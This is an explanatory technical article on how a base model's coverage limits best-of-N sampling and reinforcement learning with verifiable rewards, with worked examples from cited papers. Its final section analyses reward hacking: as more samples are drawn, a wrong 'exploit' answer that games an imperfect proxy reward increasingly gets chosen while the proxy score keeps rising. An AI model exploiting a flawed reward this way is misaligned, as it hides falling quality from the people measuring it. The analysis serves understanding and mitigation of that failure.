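# Base-model coverage as a limit on best-of-N sampling and reinforcement-learning fine-tuning

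## What do coverage, pass@k, best-of-N and RLVR mean?

A large language model gets most of its abilities from pretraining, where it learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. Developers commonly get better answers from the pretrained model in two ways. They can draw many answers to the same question and keep the best, which leaves the model unchanged, or they can train it further by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded answers more likely. Both methods start from answers that the pretrained model already produces with some probability. Theorists call the probability that the model gives to good answers its coverage, and they have proved that coverage limits how much repeated sampling can improve answers. Whether it also limits reinforcement learning is less settled. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning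 Capacity in LLMs*, argued that it does, at least with the training methods then in use, but other researchers dispute this.

### Whole answers and their probabilities

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. Multiplying the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer gives π(y | x), the probability of the whole answer y to the prompt x. Most of the theory treats the model as a distribution over complete answers, which reinforcement-learning researchers call a policy.

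The base model, π_base, is the policy that generates the samples or that reinforcement learning starts from. Alignment papers usually write it as π_ref. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) allows for a base policy that has already been fine-tuned after pretraining, on examples or on human preferences.

Any one long answer is improbable. If an answer has 500 tokens and the model gives each token probability 0.98, the whole answer has probability of about 0.00004. But a question usually has many correct answers that differ only in wording or in the order of steps. The chance that a single sample is correct, p, is the total probability of all the correct answers.

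Suppose a base model faces a large set of prompts, half easy (success probability p = 0.5) and half hard (p = 0.001). These numbers are invented, but the spread is not unusual. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) includes three programming problems on which the model Codex had success probabilities of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

### Selecting answers and training on them

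Best-of-N sampling has one parameter, N. The user draws N independent answers from the base model, rates each with a scoring function, and keeps the answer with the highest score. Huang and colleagues distinguish the true reward r*, which is what the user wants (such as a valid proof or a helpful reply), from the proxy reward r̂, the imperfect score that a learned reward model supplies in its place. The two can be identical when a proof checker does the scoring, but a learned reward model's score differs from the true reward on some answers. Choosing the highest-scoring of many answers can then lead to reward hacking, in which the proxy reward rises while the true reward stays flat or falls.

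Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses an automatic check during training. For each prompt, the current model generates a group of answers. A program compares each final answer with a known solution, or runs unit tests on it, and returns a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters to make correct answers more probable and incorrect ones less probable, and the next round samples from the adjusted model.

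GRPO, a widely used algorithm of this kind, weights each answer by its advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If four answers in a group of eight are correct, the correct ones get an advantage of +1 and the others −1. If only one is correct, it gets about +2.6 and the others about −0.4 each, so a correct answer gets more weight when it is rare. If none is correct, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. An easy prompt from the example produces a group with both correct and incorrect answers more than 99 percent of the time, while a hard prompt does so 0.8 percent of the time.

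Many training recipes also include KL regularisation, a penalty on how far the trained model's answer distribution moves from that of a reference model, often the base model. The penalty is proportional to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(p/q) over answers sampled from the trained model, where p is the trained model's probability for the answer and q is the reference model's. Sharpening means making answers that the base model already gives more likely, without adding new ones.

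### pass@k and its estimator

The usual metric for repeated sampling is pass@k, the share of prompts for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. For a prompt with success probability p, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In the example, pass@1 is about 0.25. At k = 100, the easy prompts are almost certain to be solved and each hard prompt has a chance of about 0.095, so pass@100 is about 0.55. Pass@k reaches about 0.82 at k = 1,000 and is practically 1 at k = 10,000.

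With an exact check, best-of-N returns a correct answer whenever the N draws contain one, so its success rate is pass@N. With an imperfect score, it can miss a correct answer among the draws, so pass@N is only an upper bound on its success rate. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) uses "precision" for the separate ability to pick the correct answer from the samples.

Measuring pass@k by drawing exactly k answers per problem is noisy. Chen and colleagues instead draw a larger number n (200 in their experiments, for k up to 100), count the c correct ones, and ask how often a random selection of k out of the n would contain no correct answer. That fraction is

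(n − c)/n × (n − c − 1)/(n − 1) × … , with k factors,

or, in the usual notation, "n − c choose k" divided by "n choose k". One minus the fraction, averaged over problems, is the estimate. It is unbiased because any k of the n independent draws are themselves k independent draws.

Estimating p by c/n and substituting it into 1 − (1 − p)^k is simpler, but biased. With 200 draws per prompt, about 82 percent of the hard prompts yield no correct answer and 16 percent yield exactly one. For a prompt with one correct answer, the unbiased estimator gives a pass@100 of 0.5, while the simpler method gives 0.39. Averaged over all hard prompts, the unbiased estimator gives the true value of 0.095, while the simpler method gives 0.076, which is a fifth too low. The unbiased estimate is still rough for any single prompt, and it can't be computed for k greater than n.

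### Four measures of coverage

The word "coverage" has two meanings. Brown and colleagues use it for the share of problems that at least one of k samples solves, which is pass@k. In the theoretical literature, it describes the base model's probabilities, and smaller numbers mean better coverage.

Three of the four theoretical measures need a comparator policy π*, a better policy with which to compare the method's result. All three use the ratio π*(y)/π_base(y), which is large when the comparator often gives an answer that the base model rarely gives. In the example, the comparator samples from the base model and discards every incorrect answer, so the ratio for every correct answer is 1/p, which is 2 on an easy prompt and 1,000 on a hard one.

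Huang and colleagues define the average and uniform coefficients for one prompt at a time. The coverage profile comes from *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025), and response coverage comes from *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026).

| Measure | Definition | Question it answers | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average coverage coefficient, C | Mean of π*(y)/π_base(y) when y comes from π* | How under-represented are the comparator's answers in the base model, on average? | 2 (easy prompt), 1,000 (hard prompt) |
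| Uniform coverage coefficient, C∞ | Largest value of π*(y)/π_base(y) over all answers | How under-represented is the worst-covered answer? | 2 (easy prompt), 1,000 (hard prompt) |
| Coverage profile, Cov_N | Probability, under π*, that π*(y)/π_base(y) is at least N | How much of what the comparator does is out of reach for roughly N draws? | Cov_100 = 0.5 |
| Response coverage | Average over prompts of 1 divided by the probability of an optimal answer | How many draws does the first optimal answer take, on average over prompts? | 501 |

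C and C∞ agree here only because the comparator treats all correct answers alike. Suppose that on some prompt the base model gives one good answer with probability 0.5 and another with probability 0.000001, while the comparator gives them with probabilities 0.999 and 0.001. The ratios of comparator probability to base-model probability are about 2 and 1,000. C is about 3 because the comparator rarely gives the second answer, but C∞ is 1,000. In other cases the gap can be exponentially large, so a guarantee that depends on C∞ may be far weaker than one that depends on C.

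The ratio also depends on the comparator. If the comparator always wrote one particular proof, word for word, the ratio could be enormous even when the base model often finds some proof. Response coverage avoids this because it uses only the total probability of the optimal answers.

Averages over prompts can mislead. A pass@1 of 0.25 corresponds to an average wait of about four draws only if every prompt has p = 0.25. In the example, the average wait is 501 draws, of which the hard half contributes 500, but no individual prompt has an expected wait near 501. The wait is 2 draws for the easy half and 1,000 for the hard half. The coverage profile shows the two groups separately. It equals 1 up to N = 2, then 0.5 until N = 1,000, and zero after that. KL divergence is the mean of the logarithm of the same ratio, so it can look moderate even when the tail is very bad.

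Now suppose that training raises the probability of a correct answer from 0.5 to 0.9 on the easy prompts and lowers it from 0.001 to 0.0001 on the hard ones. Pass@1, which is the average reward here, rises from 0.25 to 0.45, but pass@100 falls from 0.55 to 0.50 and response coverage rises from 501 to about 5,000. Huang, Jiang and colleagues use the term "coverage collapse" for cases where the probability of optimal answers falls during training while the average reward rises.

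Experimenters report pass@k rather than the coverage profile or response coverage mostly because they can measure it. The coverage profile depends on the comparator's exact probabilities, which are generally unknown. Response coverage requires 1/p for every prompt, and on most of the hard prompts 200 draws would give an estimate of zero for p, leaving 1/p undefined.

### Three senses of "limit"

The claim that a base model "limits" what sampling or training can reach may mean that the model gives the right answer zero probability, that the answer is too rare to turn up within a given sampling budget, or that it is too rare for training to reach with the available compute.

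An answer's probability is almost never exactly zero. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?* that a softmax with finite scores gives every token a positive probability, and so also every finite string of tokens that the generation rules permit. But those rules can exclude some answers. Evaluators often use nucleus sampling, which at each step keeps only the most likely tokens that together make up, say, 95 percent of the probability. An answer that needs a discarded token then has zero probability, as does one that exceeds the length cap. Wu and colleagues therefore define a model's success probability under a stated decoding protocol, which includes any truncation and the temperature, a setting that spreads probability over more tokens or concentrates it on fewer. Temperature alone can matter a good deal. For one mid-sized Codex model, the best setting was 0.2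 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100.

Positive probability is a very weak assurance, though. Typing tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce a given 100-token answer with probability 10^−500, which is still positive. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that, with unlimited samples, their own method would solve every problem using any model that gives every sequence some probability, so only a feasible budget is of interest.

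With n samples, at least one success is nearly certain if p is well above 1/n and unlikely if p is well below it. Brown and colleagues found cases on both sides. On a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02 percent with one sample and 7.1 percent with 10,000. Eight Pythia models solved none with 10,000 samples per problem, although by the softmax argument each gave correct programs some probability. A run of failures can only put an upper bound on p. After 1,000 failures in a row on one prompt, we can say with 95 percent confidence that p is below about 0.003, so p could still be as small as it is for the hard prompts in the example.

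Training pools samples over many prompts and steps, so an answer can be too rare for a user to expect in 100 samples but still common enough to train on. Yue and colleagues trained on batches of 128 prompts with eight answers each, for up to 450 steps. If half of those prompts were hard ones with p = 0.001, and p stayed constant, about two in five batches would contain a correct answer to a hard prompt, and the full 450 steps would produce about 230 such answers. A user who sampled a single hard prompt 100 times would get no correct answer about nine times out of ten. If p were one in a million, the same run would produce an average of 0.23 correct answers to hard prompts, and nearly four runs in five would produce none.

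Training changes p. Training on easy prompts may raise or lower it on hard ones, and much of the dispute over RLVR is about which of these happens. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, interpret the uniform coefficient, taken over all prompts, as roughly the number of draws needed to get a high reward by chance. In their framework, poor coverage raises the number of answers that any algorithm must generate, but choosing more carefully which answers to submit for checking can keep the number of reward labels small.

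## How far can best-of-N go when answers are checked exactly?

When a program checks every answer without error, the success rate of best-of-N equals pass@N. Drawing more samples therefore never lowers the success rate, although it can when an imperfect reward model picks the answer. How fast the rate rises with N depends on p, the base model's probability of answering a prompt correctly, and on how p varies across prompts.

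### The failure rate over one prompt and over many

If each draw on a prompt is independently correct with probability p, all N draws are wrong with probability (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) for small p. The chance of failure is then about 37 percent when N is 1/p, 5 percent when N is 3/p, and 0.005 percent when N is 10/p.

Over many prompts the failure rate is the average of (1 − p)^N, and there is a simple bound on it. The first correct answer takes 1/p draws on average. By Markov's inequality, a quantity that is never negative exceeds N with probability at most its mean divided by N, so best-of-N fails on the prompt with probability at most 1/(pN). Averaging 1/p over prompts gives the response coverage, and therefore

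average failure rate ≤ response coverage / N.

Huang and colleagues use this bound in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* as the standard that a good reinforcement-learning algorithm should match. Drawing N = (response coverage)/ε answers per prompt is enough to reduce the failure rate to ε.

In the earlier example, half the prompts have p = 0.5 and half have p = 0.001. The response coverage is 501, so the bound gives 50,100 draws for a failure rate of 1 percent. About 3,900 are enough, because the failure probability on each prompt falls exponentially with the number of draws, which Markov's inequality doesn't take into account. The average of 1/p is also sensitive to rare, very hard prompts. If one prompt in a million has p = 10^−12, the response coverage is at least a million, even though giving up on that prompt would raise the failure rate by at most one in a million.

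### Sufficient and necessary coverage

The coverage profile avoids this problem because it measures how much of the comparator's behaviour is out of reach, not how far out of reach it is. In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen and colleagues prove that a good coverage profile is sufficient for best-of-N to succeed and, in a weaker sense, necessary.

For sufficiency, choose a threshold M and a tolerance ε. If Cov_M is at most 1/2 and

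N ≥ 2M · log(1/ε),

then the expected reward of best-of-N falls short of the comparator's by at most Cov_M + ε. This holds for any reward between 0 and 1 (logarithms here are natural).

The argument for one prompt uses rejection sampling. Suppose we keep each draw y with probability π*(y)/(M·π_base(y)), but discard it if the ratio π*(y)/π_base(y) is M or more. The kept draws follow the comparator's distribution restricted to answers with a ratio below M. Each draw is kept with probability (1 − Cov_M)/M, which is at least 1/(2M). The chance that none of the N draws is kept is therefore at most e^(−N/(2M)), which is at most ε by the condition on N. Best-of-N returns the draw with the highest reward, which is at least as good as any kept draw.

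In the example, Cov_3 is 0.5. With ε = 0.01, 28 draws guarantee a shortfall of at most 0.51, and the true shortfall is about 0.49. Guaranteeing a shortfall of at most 0.01 requires a threshold just above 1,000 and therefore about 9,200 draws. That is more than the 3,900 needed but far fewer than the 50,100 calculated from response coverage.

The necessity result is that for any base model, any comparator and any N of at least 2, there is a task on which best-of-N's success probability is lower than the comparator's by at least half of Cov_2N, the coverage profile at threshold 2N. In this task, an answer is correct exactly when the comparator gives it at least 2N times as often as the base model does. The comparator therefore succeeds with probability Cov_2N. A single draw from the base model is correct with probability at most Cov_2N/(2N), so the probability that at least one of N draws is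 correct is at most Cov_2N/2.

This is a worst-case statement, since the task depends on the base model and the comparator. On a particular task, best-of-N can do well even with a very poor coverage profile. For example, the comparator may always write one proof that the base model rarely produces, while the checker accepts any valid proof. Chen and colleagues acknowledge a version of this. Where only the final answer counts, as in many mathematics benchmarks, the base model only needs to cover the final answers, and its coverage of them is never worse than its coverage of whole texts.

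### What cross-entropy implies about coverage

A base model gets its coverage from pretraining, which adjusts the model to give high probability to the texts in its corpus. The usual measure of success is cross-entropy, the average of −log π_base(y) over texts from the corpus. If π_data is the distribution those texts come from, cross-entropy exceeds its minimum by the KL divergence from π_data to π_base, the average of log(π_data(y)/π_base(y)) over texts drawn from π_data.

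Chen and colleagues first ask how well the base model covers π_data, then use a chain rule to transfer the result to the task. Suppose one in ten answers in the data is correct, and the base model fails to cover a fraction ε of the data at threshold N/10. Then the fraction of correct answers it fails to cover at threshold N is at most 10ε.

KL divergence gives an immediate bound. The coverage profile is the probability that the log-ratio is at least log N, and KL is the mean of the same log-ratio. If the mean is small, large values must be rare:

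Cov_N ≤ KL / log(N/e), for N above e.

The e is there because the log-ratio can be negative, and Markov's inequality applies only to nonnegative variables. Setting the right-hand side equal to ε and solving for N gives N ≈ exp(KL/ε), up to a factor of e. With KL = 1 and a target of ε = 0.1, that is about 22,000 draws.

The formula is useless for long answers. The log-ratio of a whole answer is the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens, so KL generally grows with length. If the log-ratio averages only 0.01 per token, KL is 10 for 1,000-token answers, and the formula gives e^100, or about 10^43, draws.

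A better proof can't remove this growth. Chen and colleagues consider a language model with a single adjustable parameter. For any method of fitting it, some data distribution gives a KL of at least H/(4n) with probability at least one quarter, where H is the number of tokens per answer and n is the number of training examples. The conversion from KL to coverage can't be improved much either, because for every N some pair of distributions nearly attains the bound. Yet repeated sampling does work on long answers, so any explanation has to use something more specific about how models learn.

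### Why coverage generalises faster

A case with two possible answers, 0 and 1, shows a problem with KL divergence. Suppose the answer 1 has probability p* = 0.001 in the data, and maximum likelihood sets the model's probability for that answer to its frequency in the training examples. With 1,000 examples, the chance that the answer 1 never appears is 37 percent. The model then gives it probability zero, and the KL divergence is infinite. Since this can happen with any finite number of examples, the expected KL is infinite too.

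Coverage is good throughout. With probability 1 − δ, Cov_N is at most of order log(1/δ)/n, where n is the number of examples. If no 1 appears among them, the model misses an answer that makes up 0.001 of the data, so Cov_N is 0.001 however large N is. If n is well above 1/p*, the observed frequency of 1 is almost certainly at least half of p*, so the model underestimates its probability by at most a factor of two. Unlike KL, the coverage profile depends only on how often the model misses an answer, not on how badly.

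The main theorem of *The Coverage Principle* extends this to general classes of models. Let K(a) measure the richness of the class. It is the logarithm of the number of reference models that one needs so that every model in the class lies within a of some reference model, in log-probability, on every prompt and answer. With n training examples and N of at least 8, the maximum-likelihood model satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

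Cov_N ≲ (1/log N) · min over a of [K(a)/n + a] + [K(c·log N) + log(1/δ)]/n,

where c is a constant and ≲ hides another constant factor. The expression min[K(a)/n + a] is the usual statistical cost of learning from n examples. Here it shrinks by a factor of log N, so coverage gets better as the sampling budget grows. The remaining term corresponds to the two-answer example, where something is simply missing from the data. It measures the richness of the class only at the very coarse resolution c·log N.

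The best comparable guarantee for KL that Chen and colleagues know of has an extra factor, the logarithm of the largest possible ratio between π_data and a model in the class, which can grow in proportion to the length of the answer. The coverage bound doesn't have this factor, and in this sense coverage generalises faster than cross-entropy.

The proof relies on the logarithm in the training objective. Whenever the model gives a training text N times less probability than π_data does, its log-likelihood on that text is lower by log N. A model with many such texts would fit the corpus worse than π_data, so maximum likelihood would never select it if π_data belongs to the model class.

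Length can still affect the result through K. In linear models, K grows only logarithmically with length when there are few parameters, but can grow polynomially when there are many. For the latter case, Chen and colleagues prove a separate bound whose main term is √(σ²/(n·log N)), where σ² adds up how unpredictable each token is given the text before it. σ² stays small if most tokens are almost fully predictable and only a few are real choices, which is plausible for ordinary text. If every token is a real choice, σ² grows with length and the advantage disappears.

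The theorem also applies to the exact maximiser of the likelihood, which nobody computes for a large model. Chen and colleagues construct linear models whose coverage worsens in proportion to length when the models are trained by stochastic gradient descent with a single pass over the data. Rescaling each gradient by its size removes the problem in theory. They suspect that Adam, a widely used optimiser that does something similar, has the same benefit, but haven't proved it.

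Two assumptions matter more than these technicalities. The theorem requires the model class to contain π_data exactly, and no class of transformers contains the true distribution of human writing. Chen and colleagues weaken this requirement in some settings. They also assume that the data already cover the task, which is the more serious restriction for hard problems. In the two-answer example, suppose the task is to answer 1. The data give that answer one time in a thousand, so the chain rule multiplies the coverage error of 0.001 by a thousand, and the resulting bound of 1 guarantees nothing. No guarantee is possible here, because a model that never saw a 1 will fail however many samples are drawn. The theorem therefore guarantees little about skills that are rare in the corpus, although pretraining reliably passes on common ones.

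### When KL improves and coverage gets worse

Chen and colleagues built an artificial task on which KL and coverage do not move together during training. A small transformer reads a graph's edges and writes a path from a start node to a target through eight intermediate layers of four nodes each. Two nodes lead onward in two of the layers, and only one does in each of the others, so each graph has four valid paths. The training data include one of the four for each graph. A rule based on odd and even node numbers picks that path in 90 percent of graphs, and the opposite rule picks it in the other 10 percent. The prompt contains a clue to which rule applies, but it is too hard for the model to learn.

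The researchers pretrained the model on a broader mixture of graphs, then trained it on this task for 50,000 steps. KL fell throughout training, but the coverage profile improved at first and then worsened in the second half, as the model settled on the more common rule. KL and the coverage profile predicted pass@N about equally well across checkpoints for small N, but the coverage profile was clearly better for large N.

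A simplified calculation with invented numbers shows how this can happen. The model can't distinguish the two kinds of graph, so suppose it assigns probability q to the path under the common rule and 1 − q to the path under the rare one.

| | Early checkpoint, q = 0.5 | Late checkpoint, q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| KL from the data | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Cov_5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| pass@1 | 50% | 82% |
| pass@10 | 99.9% | 96.5% |

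The late checkpoint is better for a user who samples once and worse for one who samples ten times. Someone choosing a checkpoint by cross-entropy would pick the late one in either case.

A second experiment varied the length of the path, with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. KL at the end of training rose in proportion to length, while the coverage profile didn't change. In this experiment, 5 percent of the graphs followed a rule that the model couldn't learn, and the number of valid paths in them doubled with every two added layers. When a model guesses among those paths, its log-ratio rises steadily with length, but these graphs can never contribute more than 0.05 to the coverage profile. The researchers designed both tasks to produce the effects they found, so the experiments confirm the mechanism but don't show how often it matters in ordinary pretraining.

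Evidence from real language models is mixed. Chen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Feng Chen and others in which pass@N sometimes got worse as training went on. But *Diversity or Precision?* (2025) includes results for models with 20 billion parameters at four checkpoints in pretraining, under three variants of the training objective. Pass@64 on the mathematics benchmark MATH-500 rose at each successive checkpoint, from between 44 and 48 percent after 125 billion tokens to between 64 and 65 percent after 500 billion. Scores on a few of the other benchmarks dipped slightly at the last checkpoint.

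A developer who wants a base model for heavy sampling could therefore do better than choosing the checkpoint with the lowest cross-entropy. The coverage profile can't be computed directly because π_data is unknown, so Chen and colleagues propose comparing checkpoints with one another in a tournament. For each checkpoint and each rival, the developer computes the share of held-out texts to which the checkpoint gives at least N times less probability than the rival does. The developer then chooses the checkpoint whose largest share against any rival is smallest.

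With a threshold of 4, the early checkpoint in the table beats the late one in the tournament. On 10 percent of the texts, the late checkpoint gives the observed path one-fifth the probability that the early one does, while the early one's probability is never lower than the late one's by more than a factor of 1.8. In the graph experiment, the checkpoints chosen by the tournament had better pass@N than those with the lowest KL.

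The tournament's guarantee holds even if no checkpoint matches π_data, but it compares the winner's coverage profile at a high threshold with the best checkpoint's at a low one. With N = 100 and one choice of the theorem's free parameter, the winner's profile at 1,000 is at most a constant times the sum of the best checkpoint's profile at 10, a penalty of 0.1 and a sampling error. A more elaborate version that also samples from the checkpoints removes the penalty under a stronger assumption.

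### What repeated sampling has achieved

In the 2024 experiments that made repeated sampling popular, Brown and colleagues gave DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct up to 250 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs with unit tests as the checker. The model solved 15.9 percent of the issues with one attempt and 56 percent with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time solved 43 percent. Repeated sampling could also save money, since five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model solved 29.6 percent for about $11 in total, while one attempt per issue with GPT-4o solved 24 percent for $39.

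With the same amount of computation, Llama-3-8B-Instruct could draw more samples than the 70-billion-parameter version, and it solved more problems on two sets of mathematical word problems and one set of formal proofs. But on CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, the larger model almost always did better.

Brown and colleagues found that the formula pass@k ≈ exp(a·k^b), with a and b negative, roughly fit many of their curves but fit some poorly, including one on formal proofs. With k on a logarithmic scale, the curves for models from the same family had similar shapes but were shifted sideways. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) uses a related regularity by fitting a single formula to model size and log₂ k together, then predicting single-attempt accuracy at model sizes left out of the fit. The formula described the pass@k curves well and generally improved on the baseline forecast,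 but the paper's main method did better.

These curves rise slowly even though failure on each problem falls exponentially. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) traces this to the hardest problems. After k draws, the remaining failures come almost entirely from problems with p around 1/k or below, so how quickly average failure falls depends on how many problems have p close to zero. If the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the average failure rate falls in proportion to k^(−b), which is a power law. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) states this theorem and the opposite case: if the density vanishes fast enough near zero, for instance like exp(−1/p), failure falls faster than any power of k.

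Measured success rates fit this account. On 128 mathematics problems, the Pythia models had many success rates near zero, in roughly the pattern a power law requires. Llama 3 8B Instruct didn't show this pattern on a set of harmful requests, and its failure rate under repeated jailbreak attempts didn't follow a power law.

Response coverage is informative only when the exponent b is greater than 1, because otherwise the average of 1/p is infinite. If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then b = 1 and the average failure rate after N draws is exactly 1/(N + 1). Best-of-N works quite well in this case, but response coverage is infinite, so the bound from the start of this section is vacuous.

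In *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify*, Singh and Singh (2026) reanalyzed the samples published by Brown and colleagues, using the records of 10,000 attempts per problem by Llama-3 models. Their counts give the following shares of problems left unsolved.

| Problems and model | After 16 draws | After 1,000 | After 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school arithmetic), 70B | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0% |
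| MATH (harder word problems), 70B | 19.3% | 3.1% | 1.6% |
| MATH, 8B | 33.1% | 6.7% | 1.6% |
| CodeContests, 70B | 84.2% | 71.3% | 62.1% |

On MATH, the small model catches up with the large one by 10,000 draws, but the check covers only the final answer, so lucky guesses count. On CodeContests, going from 1,000 draws to 10,000 lowers the unsolved share by only nine percentage points and leaves 87 of 140 problems unsolved. For each of these problems, p is probably below 0.0003.

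Most people can't draw 10,000 samples per problem, so they extrapolate from fewer. The most common method fits a straight line to the logarithm of pass@k against the logarithm of k. In *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025) explain why this often gives inaccurate forecasts. The points on the line all come from the same samples, so their errors are correlated, and the trend at small k may not continue at large k. Suppose the failure rate is 0.9/k + 0.05/k^0.2. At k = 10 the first term is about three times the second, so a line fitted at small k will mostly reflect the first term's steep decline. At k = 10,000 the second term is nearly 90 times the first, and the true curve is much flatter than the forecast.

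They instead model how p varies across problems with a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1, and fit it to the number of successes on each problem. They also give more of the samples to the problems that look hardest. They checked the method against 10,000 real samples per problem, and it was at least as accurate as the older ones for every model and budget they tried.

Singh and Singh show that any such forecast depends heavily on the assumed curve. With n draws per problem, the success counts determine only the averages of p, p² and so on up to p^n. For k above n, pass@k also depends on the averages of higher powers, which in general can be learned only from more draws per problem, not from more problems. For the 70B model on MATH, even if the distribution of success counts at 16 draws per problem were known exactly, the failure rate at 1,000 draws could be anywhere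 between 0.003 and 7.6 percent. At 64 draws per problem, the range shrinks to between 3.1 and 3.2 percent, though a real benchmark has too few problems to estimate the distribution that precisely.

The beta distribution failed worst on GSM8K. Fitted to the counts from 64 draws per problem, it predicted that 0.001 percent of problems would remain unsolved after 1,000 draws, but the true share was about 200 times higher. One problem out of 127 caused the error. The model solved that problem in 13 of 10,000 attempts and every other problem more than a fifth of the time, and a smooth curve fitted to the rest gave almost no probability to a success rate that low. In simulations by Kazdan and colleagues, concentrating draws on the hardest problems helped most when, as here, there were a few very hard problems among many easy ones.

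## Why can drawing more samples make the chosen answer worse, and can that be prevented?

Consider a prompt to which the base model gives honest correct answers with total probability 0.001. With probability 0.00001 it gives an exploit, which is a wrong answer that gets a slightly higher proxy reward than a correct one. Let the proxy score be 1 for the exploit, 0.99 for an honest correct answer and 0 for everything else. Best-of-N returns a correct answer when the N draws include at least one honest answer and no exploit, which happens with probability

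(1 − 0.00001)^N − (1 − 0.00101)^N.

| N | Correct | Exploit | Other wrong answer | Mean proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 62.6% | 1.0% | 36.4% | 0.630 |
| 4,600 | 94.5% | 4.5% | 1.0% | 0.981 |
| 10,000 | 90.5% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 0.991 |
| 100,000 | 36.8% | 63.2% | 0.0% | 0.996 |

Accuracy peaks near N = 4,600 and then falls. The proxy score keeps rising up to N = 100,000, where most of the returned answers are exploits, so someone who watched only that score would miss the drop in accuracy.

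Suppose an honest answer is a hundred times more likely than an exploit in a single draw, but the exploit scores higher. Best-of-N returns the top-scoring draw, so it selects an exploit if even one appears, however many honest answers are in the pool. This selection can make an answer at most N times as likely as it was under the base model, whereas training against the same proxy has no such limit unless a penalty imposes one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest of many bids tends to overestimate what the item is worth.

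Researchers observed this decline before they had a theory of it. Huang and colleagues credit several earlier papers for this observation, including *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) and *Inference Scaling fLaws* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024). The second is about imperfect verifiers, which accept some wrong answers.

A verifier that only passes or fails answers causes a milder version of the problem. Suppose correct answers have total probability p and always pass, while the wrong answers that pass have total probability f. A randomly chosen passing answer is then correct with probability p/(p + f), however many draws it took to find one. More draws raise accuracy towards this ceiling and never lower it. With an exact checker, f is zero and the ceiling is 100 percent. If f = 0.00001, the ceiling is 99 percent on a prompt with p = 0.001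 but only 50 percent on one with p = 0.00001. On a prompt that the model never solves, more draws can only turn "no answer found" into a wrong answer. Accuracy on a single prompt can fall only if the score ranks some wrong answers above the right ones.

### How much proxy error costs any method

Huang and colleagues measure the quality of a proxy by its mean squared error on the base model's own answers:

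ε² = mean of (r̂(y) − r*(y))² when y comes from π_base.

In the example, almost all of the error comes from the exploit, whose score is wrong by 1. The exploit has a probability of 0.00001, so ε² is about 0.00001 and ε is about 0.003, which makes the proxy excellent by this measure.

A small average error can still be a large error on the answers that a method selects. Take any policy π whose average coverage coefficient is C. Its mean absolute proxy error is the base model's mean of (π/π_base)·|r̂ − r*|. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of the base model's mean of (π/π_base)² times ε². The base model's mean of (π/π_base)² is the same thing as the mean of π/π_base under π, which is C. So

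mean proxy error under π ≤ √(C·ε²).

For a policy that gives only correct answers in the example, C is 1,000 and the bound is 0.1, about thirty times ε.

No method can do much better than this in the worst case. Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method and any C of at least 16 (up to the largest value that the base model allows), there is a task with proxy error ε² and a comparator with coefficient at most C on which the method's expected true reward falls short of the comparator's by at least

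¼·√(C·ε²).

More sampling doesn't help, because the method can judge answers only by the proxy. It must therefore behave the same way on two tasks that share a proxy but differ in which high-scoring answers are good.

With the example's numbers, the lower bound is 0.025. The example is easier than the worst case because picking at random among all answers that score above 0.9 would give a correct answer 99 percent of the time.

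### Why best-of-N does worse than that

For best-of-N, and rewards between 0 and 1, Huang and colleagues prove that the shortfall is at most a constant times

C·log(1/ε)/N + √(N·ε²),

provided N is at least a constant times C·log(1/ε).

The first term is the loss from drawing too few answers. By Markov's inequality, the comparator places at most C/M of its probability on answers that it gives more than M times as often as the base model does, so the rejection-sampling argument from the previous section misses only about C/N of the comparator's probability. The second term is the loss from drawing too many. Best-of-N never makes an answer more than N times as likely as it is under the base model, so its coverage coefficient is at most N, and the Cauchy–Schwarz bound above becomes √(N·ε²).

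In the table, the harm from the exploit grows roughly in proportion to N at first, faster than the bound, which grows with the square root of N. The bound is larger because it must hold for every error with the same ε². For example, an answer with probability 0.001 whose score is too high by 0.1 contributes 0.00001 to ε², the same as the exploit. At N = 1,000, that answer would lower expected true reward by about 0.06, while the exploit lowers it by only 0.01. The worst error for a given N has a probability of about 1/N, so the exploit is the worst error at N = 100,000.

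Setting the two terms equal and ignoring constants and logarithms gives N = (C/ε)^(2/3) and a shortfall of order (C·ε²)^(1/3). In the example, this N is about 4,600, which happens to be where accuracy peaks. At this N, each term is about 0.22, but the true shortfall is 0.055.

How the shortfall scales with the proxy's error ε matters more than these particular values. With C fixed, the smallest achievable shortfall is proportional to ε, but this bound for best-of-N is proportional to ε^(2/3). To make the shortfall ten times smaller, an optimal method needs a proxy with one-tenth of the error, while best-of-N, by this bound, needs one with about 1/32 of the error.

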